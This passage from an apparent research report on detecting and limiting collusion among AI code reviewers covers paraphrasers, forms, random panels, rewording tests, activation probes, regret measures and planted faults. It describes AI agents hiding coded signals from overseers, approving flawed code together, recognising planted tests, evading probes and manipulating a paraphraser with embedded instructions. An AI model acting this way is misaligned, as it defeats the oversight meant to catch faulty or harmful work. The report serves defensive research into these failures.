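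Dineen and colleagues then ran three new games with the paraphraser in place from the first round. The pairs learned more slowly, but after 60 rounds they were right in 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% of the tests, compared with 100% in matched games without rewriting. Testing the paraphraser only on an established code would therefore have greatly overstated its effectiveness against agents that could adapt to it.

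The meaning may have carried some of the signal that survived paraphrasing, because the paraphraser sometimes altered the facts. In 45 of its 160 rewrites of the established pairs' messages, it described logs that were available or awaiting review as under active review. In the three new games, the original and the rewrite both kept to the report and stated the same facts in only 10 of the 48 final tests. The receiver got nine of those ten right, which suggests that wording or emphasis also carried part of the code, though the sample is tiny.

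Such changes would also hurt honest reviewers. A paraphraser that turned "this could expose invoices" into "this exposes invoices" would create a false alarm, and the opposite change could hide a real fault.

### Stronger rewriting

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) tested a mild and an aggressive paraphraser on six known codes. They trained a model to summarise loan applications so that each summary secretly indicated the applicant's nationality, which determined the correct decision in their data. Two codes used formatting, such as capital or lower-case headings; two used wording, such as "employment" or "job"; and two used meaning, such as a favourable or unfavourable reading of the same education and occupation. Without paraphrasing, the model decoded all six perfectly.

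The mild paraphraser, which was told to keep every detail, failed to remove five of the six codes. Codes in the formatting or wording can therefore survive a rewrite that stays close to the original. The aggressive paraphraser was told to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure. It weakened the codes, but it also damaged content that mattered to the loan decision in 12% to 24% of summaries, depending on the code. If comments between reviewers were damaged at the same rate, an exchange of five would contain at least one damaged comment 47% to 75% of the time.

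Rewriting messages works better when the overseer knows what kind of code to expect. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) hid messages in patterns of reasoning. These messages survived a strong paraphraser better than keyword codes did, but a paraphraser with knowledge of the strategy blocked much of the hidden communication.

Anwar and colleagues also trained a paraphraser to expose a code instead of destroying it. They started with a model that reasoned about coin flips in code words, such as "Sun" for heads. They rewarded the paraphraser when its rewrites became as useful to an outside model as to the original model, and penalized it when the rewrites changed the original model's answer. After training, the outside model could use the rewritten reasoning nearly as well as the original model could. But the training needed examples of the code, a model that could use it and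 problems with known answers, which an overseer who only suspects collusion won't have.

### The paraphraser is another model to trust

Roger and Greenblatt argue that a trusted paraphraser must be too weak to read the hidden message and preserve it. But a weak model can't safely rewrite what it doesn't understand. In software, the order of two function calls might carry a signal, and a weak paraphraser may not know whether swapping them would break the program. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising text that is hard to paraphrase, for example by enforcing coding standards that leave fewer arbitrary choices.

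The paraphraser was one generation behind the best model and added about 5% to the cost at 2023 prices. If the strongest model an overseer can trust falls much further behind the reviewers, paraphrasing may lower the quality of the reviewers' comments too much for them to be useful.

A copy of the reviewers' own model would understand their comments, but it is harder to trust because it may recognise a code that comes from their shared training. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher and found that outside readers based on GPT-4.1 were at less of a disadvantage than readers based on GPT-5. Shared tendencies may explain this, but the researchers also suggest that GPT-5's stricter safeguards could have held it back.

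A paraphraser that is a copy of the reviewers may also share their motives. If it wants to protect the coding agent, it can soften a warning without decoding anything. It also writes every message the reviewers read, so it can influence all of them at once, which turns the defence into a lateral channel. Starting a new instance with no memory for each message would at least stop the paraphraser from coordinating its rewrites over time.

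Dineen and colleagues' paraphraser disrupted the agents' code even though it was a copy of them, probably because the code depended on a history that the paraphraser hadn't seen. This is somewhat reassuring about codes that reviewers develop by working together, but not about codes that any copy would find obvious.

Reviewers can also try to manipulate the paraphraser. A comment might include an instruction to leave its last sentence unchanged, and the paraphraser might follow it. Whoever checks the rewrites should also look for such instructions in the original comments.

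### Fixed forms and word limits

A program can remove simple codes in wording without using a language model. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a rule-based program that replaces equivalent wordings with a single standard form. In tests of four codes based on choices such as synonyms and contractions, with 40 trials each, the recipient did no better than chance when the program was running. Such a program has no motives and always treats the same text the same way, but it can standardise only the wordings its rules cover. A version that uses a language model, which the test did not include, could cover more but would add delay and might be manipulated.

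The overseer can go further and replace free text with a form. This removes codes in sentence structure and word choice, but the answers can still carry a message. A form with five scores on a four-point scale allows 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, so it can carry up to 10 bits (log₂ 1,024). By the 2023 estimate, four kilobytes of comments can still carry 12 bits after paraphrasing, which is only slightly more.

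A colluding reviewer can use more of this capacity when it has more freedom to choose its answers. If the code under review leaves two defensible scores for each of five questions, the reviewer can send five bits without giving a score that looks wrong, but it could send none if the evidence settled every score. Precise scoring rules and fewer questions therefore narrow the channel. Even a form with a single approve-or-reject question still carries the one bit colluders need if the other reviewers can see the answer.

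Ready-made sentences have the same weakness, as the pairs that learned a code from a choice of four showed. Agents may not even need practice if the options have a natural order. In another experiment, Dineen and colleagues asked Sol agents to match four values with four sentences about the weather, from a clear sky to a severe thunderstorm. Senders and receivers with no shared history agreed on the order every time, and a new receiver identified every value before any feedback. A new receiver did no better than guessing when the options were four almost interchangeable sentences about an inspection.

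These agents had permission to signal, so the experiment didn't test their willingness to collude. But it suggests that a severity scale from "trivial" to "critical" could give two copies a code they both understand from the start. An overseer can't easily avoid this, because honest reviewers need the scale to be ordered.

Shorter messages leave less room for codes, but also less room for evidence. A limit of 200 characters allows about 35 words. After paraphrasing, such a message would carry about 0.6 hidden bits by the 2023 estimate and 2.8 by the newer one. The higher figure is still more than an approval needs. An honest reviewer could name a fault in 35 words but couldn't include the test output that proves it.

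A reviewer can also signal through the timing of its message. If it can submit its form in any minute of an hour, its choice of minute can carry almost six bits (log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9), in addition to the information in its answers. The overseer can easily prevent this by releasing all forms at a fixed time.

### Delays, one-way messages and new partners

The overseer can also hold messages back until every reviewer has recorded a verdict. A message then can't influence the verdict on the current change, though it can influence later ones if the reviewers remember it. For example, "Billing changes are usually fine" would be just as useful to a colluding partner next week. The delay also holds back useful facts, so a reviewer that learns after recording its verdict that customers can edit the web address should be able to reopen the change.

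One-way sharing lets one reviewer pass findings to another without receiving a reply. This prevents open bargaining, but it also prevents the second reviewer from asking what an unclear comment means. One-way sharing alone doesn't prevent private codes, which developed in Dineen and colleagues' games even though messages went in only one direction. Both agents saw the score after each round, which gave the sender the feedback it needed.

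Hiding that score was much more effective. In games with the four ready-made sentences, Claude Sonnet 5 was the sender and GPT-5.6 Sol the receiver. The receiver ended up choosing correctly 65% of the time when both agents saw their true scores, and 25% of the time, the same as guessing, when neither saw a score. Clearing an agent's memory of earlier rounds also worked, especially the receiver's. For pairs of Sol agents, accuracy fell from 95% to 39% when the sender lost its memory and to 25% when the receiver did.

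An overseer who relies on one-way messages should therefore also hide what happened to earlier changes, at least from the reviewers that receive the messages. But honest reviewers then can't learn from their mistakes, so one that rejects sound changes for a bad reason may keep doing so.

Random assignment separates colluding reviewers rather than altering their messages. Suppose three reviewers in a pool of 30 share a private code. If they always work together, they can use it on every change. If the overseer draws a new panel of three for each change, all three will meet once in 4,060 changes on average, and at least two of them will meet in about 2% of changes. In the simulated conferences described earlier, reviewers' rings also gained far less under random assignment.

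A code learned with one partner may also be useless with another. In the seven games where Dineen and colleagues allowed signalling, the pairs communicated the secret in 96% of the final tests. When the receivers saw another game's history instead of their own, accuracy fell to 20%, slightly below chance.

Like rotation, random assignment is much weaker if all 30 reviewers are copies of one model with the same reason to be lenient. A shared memory would also let one pair pass its private code on to the rest. Random assignment can also make honest reviews less thorough, because a reviewer that has worked on the billing software for months may notice a fault that a newcomer would miss.

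### No contact

Isolation stops all messages between reviewers if the overseer also closes the indirect routes. Agents without memory tools still left notes in ordinary files, and reviewers can leave comments in the code. Even under complete isolation, reviewers can still make the same mistakes and arrive at the same choices without communicating.

Isolating reviewers also hides any fault that they could find only by combining what they know. Whether this matters more than herding depends on how common such faults are. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that isolated reviewers miss 0.8% of the faults that one reviewer can recognise alone, while reviewers who talk miss 6.6%. Suppose also that isolated reviewers miss every fault that takes facts from two reviewers to recognise, while reviewers who talk miss 20% of these. Isolated reviewers then miss fewer faults overall only if less than about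 7% of all faults require combined facts. The true share is probably well below that for copies that have read the same files, but it could easily be higher for reviewers with different material.

### Channels too narrow for evidence

Restricting a channel too much can lead reviewers to approve work without checking it, as the 200-character limit did in the checking game. A form can cause a similar problem with warnings. Suppose it lets a reviewer report a fault but not say where the fault is, and 30% of such reports are correct. A colleague that has no other information and is rewarded for correct verdicts does best by approving every reported change, because it will be right 70% of the time. It then approves all the changes with real faults too, so the warnings are worthless even though neither reviewer has colluded. If the form included a line number, the colleague could look at the line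 and decide for itself.

Adding the line number increases the channel's capacity again. In a change of 1,000 lines, a free choice of line can carry almost 10 bits. But a line number is safer than a score with the same capacity, because anyone can check whether that line contains a fault. A colluding reviewer that wants to avoid suspicion could still signal through its choice of line, but it would have to choose among lines with real faults.

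It is better to send the evidence by a route that reviewers can't write to. The testing software can send its complete output directly to every reviewer, while the reviewers exchange only short claims about it. Their channel can then be narrow without reviewers having to guess what the evidence shows. The form should also let reviewers report that they couldn't check something, so that they don't have to approve or reject when a log is missing.

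### Comparing the options

When three copies of a model review the same code, the overseer probably needs to do little more than send the evidence directly to each copy, give each its own form, and use new instances for each code change. Paraphrasing messages makes more sense when reviewers have different material and need to explain it to one another, but the overseer should still assume that a one-bit signal can get through.

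| Option | What it removes | What it leaves | What honest reviewers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild paraphrasing | Some codes in exact wording | Codes in meaning, and some in format or wording | Exact wording, and sometimes accuracy |
| Aggressive paraphrasing | More codes in format and wording | Codes in meaning, and codes that adapt to the paraphraser | Important content in some messages |
| Fixed form | Codes in free text | Codes in the choice of answers or the time of delivery | Reasons, and anything the form doesn't ask about |
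| Word limit | Long hidden messages | One-bit signals | Logs and detailed evidence |
| Delay until all verdicts are in | Influence on the current verdict | Influence on later verdicts | Facts that arrive in time to help |
| One-way messages with outcomes hidden | Bargaining, and codes learned from feedback | Codes that the reviewers already share | Answers to questions, and lessons from past mistakes |
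| Random panels | Codes that depend on a shared history | Motives and codes common to the whole pool | Familiarity with the work and with colleagues |
| No contact | All messages, if indirect routes are closed | Shared mistakes and obvious choices | Faults that only combined facts reveal |

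## Tests that reveal collusion

Reviewers can still collude to some extent over restricted channels, so an overseer also needs ways to detect it. The simplest is to have another model read the reviewers' messages. This can catch reviewers that discuss their plans openly, but colluders often write nothing incriminating, and a monitor sensitive enough to flag faint hints will also flag honest reviewers.

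*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* measures how little evidence of collusion there may be in agents' public discussion. Its committees of three to eight agents discuss two options for four rounds and then vote, and some members have secret instructions to steer the vote towards the worse option. In a second version, a review board decides whether to merge a code change with a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check. In 57% of the committee attempts and 52% of the code review attempts, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote.

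The researchers then built a classifier that used as input the option each member had supported in every round. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 5% of the attempts in committees and 36% in code review. Ordinary text monitors, which could also pick up tone and hedging, caught between 10% and 25% of the committee attempts.

### Rewording a message for the partner and an outsider

Denamganaï's test measures how the recipient of a message behaves. Suppose one reviewer writes a comment and a second reviewer then approves the change. The overseer has a separate model reword the comment without altering its meaning, then runs the second reviewer's model on its saved prompt several times with each version of the comment.

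The overseer does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model that has the second reviewer's role and the public history but not that reviewer's private instructions, memory or notes. A code in the wording should affect the second reviewer's decisions but not the outsider's.

For each listener, the shift in its decisions is:

shift = ½ × Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

Here P(a) is the probability that the listener takes action a after the original message, Q(a) is the probability after the reworded one, and the sum covers every possible action. The result of the test is the gap between the two average shifts:

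gap = partner's shift − outsider's shift

Suppose the second reviewer approves the change in 80% of reruns with the original comment and 20% with the reworded one. Approvals fall by 0.60 and rejections rise by 0.60, so the reviewer's shift is 0.60. The outsider approves in 35% of reruns with the original comment and 30% with the reworded one, a shift of 0.05, so the gap between the two shifts is 0.55.

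The model's output varies at random, so some shift appears even when the rewording has no effect. A reviewer that approves half the time, run five times on each version, will show an average shift of about 0.25 by chance, while one that always approves will show none. Denamganaï therefore ran each listener twice on the unchanged message and subtracted the difference between the two sets of replies from the measured shift.

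The test used the simulated market in which the first letter of one seller's message told another seller to hold or lower its price. The test had five conditions with ten markets each, and Denamganaï replayed 40 decisions for each row of the table below. Claude Haiku 5.5 also judged whether each market contained collusion, once from the first seller's messages alone and once from every seller's messages.

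| Condition | Gap (95% interval) | Markets flagged from one seller's messages | Markets flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
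| Code and a stated intention that agrees with it | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code and a stated intention that contradicts it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The last two rows come from the same ten markets, where the stated intention matched the code in some hours and not in others. The gap was large whenever there was a code and close to zero otherwise. The monitor that read everyone's messages flagged fewer code-only markets than markets with no collusion, and it never named the colluding pair.

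A possible weakness is that the outsider raised its price in 89% of its replies to the unchanged message, so it had little room to react. But when Denamganaï compared each reply with the listener's own usual price, the gaps were similar, at 0.39 to 0.64 with a code and −0.05 to 0.05 without one. Replays were also fairly faithful. With the prompt unchanged, the most common reply matched the logged action in 84% of decisions in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones.

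It's less clear how much the test adds when the code is written down. In the markets with only the code, it appeared in the partner's notes in all 40 replayed decisions, so an overseer with the saved prompts could have found it by reading them. A code that reviewers learned through practice might not appear in any note, but the gap will shrink if an outsider can learn it from the public history. To find out whether a code depends on shared history or shared weights, Denamganaï suggests using several outsiders, including one with a summary of the pair's past exchanges and one that runs on another company's model.

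The test misses codes that lie in what the reviewers choose to say, because these survive rewording. It also misses collusion that relies on shared incentives or on conventions common to every copy of the model. Colluders who expect the test could authenticate their messages so that their partners would recognise a substitute. Honest reviewers who have developed their own shorthand can also produce a gap, so a gap shows that a private channel exists but not what the reviewers use it for.

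### Comparing readers with and without the code

The steganographic gap, which Anwar and colleagues proposed, measures how much more useful a message is to someone who may know a code than to someone who doesn't. The overseer chooses a question with a known answer and gives it to two readers. The receiver is the agent that may know the code, and the sentinel is a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't. Each answers with and without the message:

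gap = (receiver's score with the message − its score without) − (sentinel's score with the message − its score without)

Suppose the receiver and the sentinel each judge whether a change contains a serious flaw, and both are right 50% of the time without the first reviewer's comment. With the comment, the receiver is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%. The receiver gains 40 points and the sentinel gains 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing this gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so three-quarters of the useful information in the comment was available only to the receiver.

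This test doesn't require the overseer to know what an innocent comment looks like. Because it removes the whole message instead of rewording it, it can also detect codes that survive paraphrasing. If the first reviewer signals through which fault it mentions, the comment can still give the receiver more information than it gives the sentinel.

In Anwar and colleagues' controlled experiments, the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the ability of the monitor. Denamganaï notes that an unrelated question produced a gap near zero, so an overseer who asks about the severity of a fault may miss a signal about how to vote. The experiments used one model communicating with itself, so they don't show how well the measure works between separate agents.

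Choosing the sentinel is difficult. If it is weaker than the receiver, it may gain less from an honest technical comment because it can't interpret the comment, which would produce a positive gap even without a code. A copy of the receiver has the right ability but may have learned the same code in training. A positive gap also shows only that the receiver can use the hidden information. Denamganaï's test measures whether the partner's own decisions depend on that information, which is closer to evidence of collusion.

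### Probing the models' internal activations

An overseer with access to the models' internals can look for collusion in their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a pattern in activations. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones and created NARCBench, a set of tests for these probes.

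The training data came from committees of four agents in 50 scenarios. The researchers told some members to collude and gave them a private channel to plan in. The probe gives each agent a score, and the overseer combines these into a group score. The simplest rule takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. With scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.0, the result is 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8.

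These rules need activations from every agent. If the overseer can't probe one of the colluders, the highest score may belong to an honest agent, and the overseer can't apply the second rule as designed. The second rule also assumes that exactly two agents collude.

Rose and colleagues then tested the probes on a blackjack task without retraining them. One agent counts cards to judge when the remaining deck favours the player, and uses ordinary table talk to tell a teammate, who can then raise its bets. The researchers told the two agents to collude, and the agents invented a new code in private before each game. Two honest agents played at the same table. The researchers ran 40 games, half of them with collusion.

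For each of four open models, the best method had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding game scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. According to the University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when it had to look for suspicious table talk. A Claude Sonnet monitor given some examples from the probes' training data caught 11 of the 20 colluding games.

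The near-perfect scores somewhat overstate the performance an overseer could expect, because each comes from the method that did best on that model. Rose and colleagues found that no method was best across all tasks, and an overseer has to choose one before seeing the results.

The probes were less reliable in other new scenarios, which included sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. These tests had 72 runs, half of them honest, so a single false alarm would put the false-alarm rate at 2.8%. That is too few runs to show whether a probe works at the low rate an overseer would need. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* trained a probe on NARCBench's committees and tested it on a larger set of committee discussions. The probe's AUROC was 0.76, and at a false-alarm rate of 1% it caught only 7% of collusion attempts.

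### Whether probes detect the instruction or the decision

In NARCBench's committees, every colluder was instructed to collude and no honest agent was. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tests this with agents that receive the same instruction and refuse. A probe trained by the NARCBench method could not tell these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A reconstruction of another published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of the agents that refused.

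The researchers then trained a probe with the refusers included as honest examples. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 86% of attempts in committees and 87% in code review, and it distinguished colluders from refusers almost perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But each refuser's prompt also contained a note that it had declined. When the researchers removed the instructions, the notes and the private messages and rescored the same public messages, that AUROC fell to 0.61 in committees and 0.75 in code review.

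Another probe was trained only on agents that had the same prompt and chose for themselves whether to collude. Its AUROC was 0.73 in the committees after the instructions had been removed, so the activations contain some trace of the decision. However, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, its best version caught only 45% of attempts to collude.

A reviewer on a panel who turns down a corrupt offer could therefore look much like one who accepts it. An overseer who replaced every flagged reviewer would sometimes remove the one most worth keeping. The alarm could still be useful if an attacker had slipped an instruction into a reviewer's input, since the overseer would want to know even if the reviewer refused to follow it.

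Probes may also detect a goal that no prompt mentions. The researchers trained a model on the replies of agents that had colluded, so that it pursued the same goal without an instruction. The probe that had mostly detected instructions achieved an AUROC of 0.995 in distinguishing this model from a control trained on honest replies. But at the earlier alarm threshold, it also flagged 21% of the control's runs and 28% of the original model's, so the overseer would have to set a new threshold from honest runs. This test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have detected some other trace of the training.

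Results are less encouraging for collusion that develops on its own, where Rose and colleagues found only partial transfer. In recordings of agents that had begun to collude openly without an instruction, the instruction-detecting probe did no better than chance, while a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89, so reading messages is sometimes the better test.

### Measuring the harm

An overseer can also judge collusion by its results. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents cooperative tasks, such as assigning software tickets, scheduling meetings or transferring hospital patients, each with a known scoring rule. The group's regret is the best total score it could have achieved minus its actual score. An individual agent's regret is how much more it could have scored if it alone had changed its action.

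To see whether a suspected coalition benefits at the others' expense, Nakamura and colleagues calculate:

coalition advantage = average regret of non-members − average regret of members

If two colluders could each have scored 2 more points and the other three agents could each have scored 6 more, the coalition's advantage is 4 points. A lucky position in the task could also produce an advantage, so the researchers compared each result with runs in which every agent shared one public channel.

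Researchers tested 19 models by giving two ordinary agents a private channel without telling them to collude. The pair's advantage rose in 11 models. This is weak evidence of collusion, because if the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models. By chance, 15 or more would rise only about 1% of the time.

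Even a real increase could have an innocent explanation. The private channel gave the pair both secrecy and more opportunity to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues couldn't fully separate the two effects. In one of their examples of an unprompted private message, two agents divide up poster work to avoid duplication, which sounds like ordinary teamwork.

The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to score the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. This score rose by at least one point in 15 models when they were told to favour the pair. But models whose messages looked more collusive did not gain a larger advantage (the correlation was −0.14). Agents often planned to collude but then chose actions that did not carry out the plan, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper".

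Colluders may sometimes be unable to do what they planned. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. Similarly, two code reviewers might agree to let a flaw through but fail because the third rejects the change. A measure of harm would miss their agreement, yet the same two reviewers might succeed on another panel. An overseer therefore needs to examine messages as well as results.

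The right measure of harm depends on the colluders' aim. When hospital coalitions included the resource manager and pursued their own reward, the group's regret stayed at its normal level of 0.04 to 0.09, so only the coalition advantage could reveal them. Coalitions that sacrificed their own reward to harm the group raised its regret to between 0.16 and 0.30. Reviewers that protect a coding agent are more like the second kind, since they may gain no points from a bad approval.

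Testing for coalition advantage also requires the overseer to know whom to suspect. Ten reviewers form 45 pairs, so if the overseer tests every pair with a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, about two pairs will be flagged even when everyone is honest. A more basic problem in code review is that calculating regret requires the right answer, and the engineer uses reviewers because nobody knows it yet.

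### Planting known faults

The overseer can supply right answers by planting faults in some of the changes and checking whether the panel reports them. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that remains plausible at the 95% level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If a panel catches all 45 planted faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6.7%. If it catches all 300 in a larger test, that upper limit falls to about 1%. If it misses one of the 300, the limit is about 1.6%.

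Repeated trials provide less evidence if their results depend on one another. Cahyono found no misses in 45 trials, but those trials used only 15 saved histories, with three planted faults each. If agents with the same history always behaved alike, the 45 trials would count as only 15, and the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 18%.

Honest reviewers also miss faults, so the overseer can give the same planted faults to the same reviewers with and without the lateral channel. Suppose the panel misses 0.8% of faults when isolated and 6.6% when its members can talk, as in the earlier herding example. With 300 faults in each condition, the overseer should see about two misses without the channel and 20 with it, a clear difference. With 45 faults, the expected numbers are less than one and about three, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

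An even more informative test uses faults that each reviewer reports when working alone. If the panel then approves the same faults after a discussion, its members were able to see them and something in the discussion changed the verdict, though that could have been honest persuasion.

The limit of 3/n applies only to faults like the ones the overseer planted. A panel that reports every missing access check might still let timing errors through. If the overseer divides 300 faults equally among ten types, a perfect result allows a miss rate of up to about 10% for each type. Colluders may also approve flaws only at certain times, such as in the last change before a release, and faults planted at other times would not reveal them.

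Planted faults take time to accumulate in normal work. If one in every 20 changes contains a planted fault, it takes 6,000 changes to accumulate 300. The engineer also has to keep all of them out of the finished software, particularly any that the panel approves.

### When reviewers recognise the test

A reviewer that recognises planted faults can report those and still hide real ones. If it recognises 80% of 300 planted faults, only the other 60 test its ordinary behaviour. Reporting all 60 shows only that its miss rate is at most about 5%, instead of the 1% that 300 unrecognised faults would show. If it recognises all 300, reporting every one provides no evidence about how it treats real faults.

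Planted faults can stand out because they look like textbook examples, don't fit the rest of the change or differ from the coding agent's usual style. Real faults that engineers found after merging a change are better. The overseer can restore the old code and ask the panel to review it again, but must hide the later history, which would show the fix. To check how recognisable planted faults are, the overseer can ask a fresh copy of the model to sort them from natural ones. If the copy does well, the reviewers may be able to spot planted faults too. Chance performance is only partly reassuring, because reviewers with memories may have clues that the copy lacks.

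Reviewers that share notes are more likely to recognize a test, because one that notices it can describe it to the others. OpenAI's agents similarly warned newcomers about a grader they believed existed. The engineer should therefore avoid telling reviewers afterwards which faults were planted.

Reviewers can know that tests exist as long as they can't identify them, and knowing may even deter collusion. If one faulty change in five is planted, reviewers that hide ten faults have an 89% chance of hiding at least one planted fault. The undercover officers in New York's electrical inspections created a similar risk for contractors. This risk deters a model only if the model tends to avoid being caught.

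Probes face the same problem. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* told agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal states. With the alarm threshold unchanged, the probe caught 71% of attempts, down from 87%, and only 55% when the colluders were also told to evade it. Much of the loss came from a general drop in scores, which the overseer could partly correct by resetting the threshold. Agents trained to evade the probe, rather than just instructed to, might be harder to catch.

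Agents can also recognise that a simulated task is a test. Nakamura and colleagues used realistic tasks and interactive simulations that varied at random, which earlier research had linked to less recognition, but they did not measure whether their agents recognised the test.

Replaying logged decisions avoids part of this difficulty, because the reviewer made the original decision during ordinary work and could not have been behaving well for a test that did not yet exist. The reviewer might still notice an altered message during the replay, especially if it knows its partner's style, so the overseer should first check that the unchanged prompt reproduces the original decision.

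### What each test requires and misses

The tests differ most in the access they need. Anyone who runs the reviewers can plant faults, but only someone with access to the models' activations can use probes. Most customers of commercial models therefore can't use probes, though developers can use them on their own models and anyone can use them on open ones.

| Test | Access needed | Main cost | What it misses |
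|---|---|---|---|
| Reading messages | The messages | One or more model calls for each discussion | Private codes, shared incentives and plans that nobody states |
| Partner and outsider | Saved prompts and the ability to rerun the model | 46 replies for each decision in Denamganaï's experiment | Codes in meaning, conventions known to every copy, and shared incentives |
| Steganographic gap | Messages, the receiver and a comparable sentinel | Questions with known answers | Information unrelated to the question, and codes the sentinel also knows |
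| Activation probes | Activations from every agent | Training examples and new thresholds for new tasks | Some collusion that develops without an instruction |
| Regret | Everyone's actions, a scoring rule and, for coalition advantage, its likely members | Calculating what the agents could have achieved | Failed attempts, and harm the scoring rule omits |
| Planted faults | The work under review and the verdicts | Hundreds of realistic faults | Selective leniency on other faults, and leniency that stops during a recognised test |

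The reply count in the second row includes replies from extra checks of whether the outsider responds to messages at all. The Oxford researchers think probes take relatively little compute to run once the activations are available.

An engineer who rents three AI reviewers could start by planting faults in the work they review. If the panel approves work with a fault that its members report when they work alone, the engineer can rerun the decision without their messages. If the panel then rejects the work, that would show the messages had changed the verdict. Next, the engineer can reword the messages without changing their meaning and give them to both the reviewers and an outside evaluator. If only the reviewers' verdicts change, that would suggest a private code.

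If rewording the messages makes no difference, the cause is probably their meaning. They may contain an honest but mistaken argument, an open agreement to be lenient, or a signal conveyed by which fault an evaluator chooses to mention. Reading the messages may distinguish the first two, but the third can look the same as an honest comment. If the panel still approves the change without any messages, the next test is to remove its memory.
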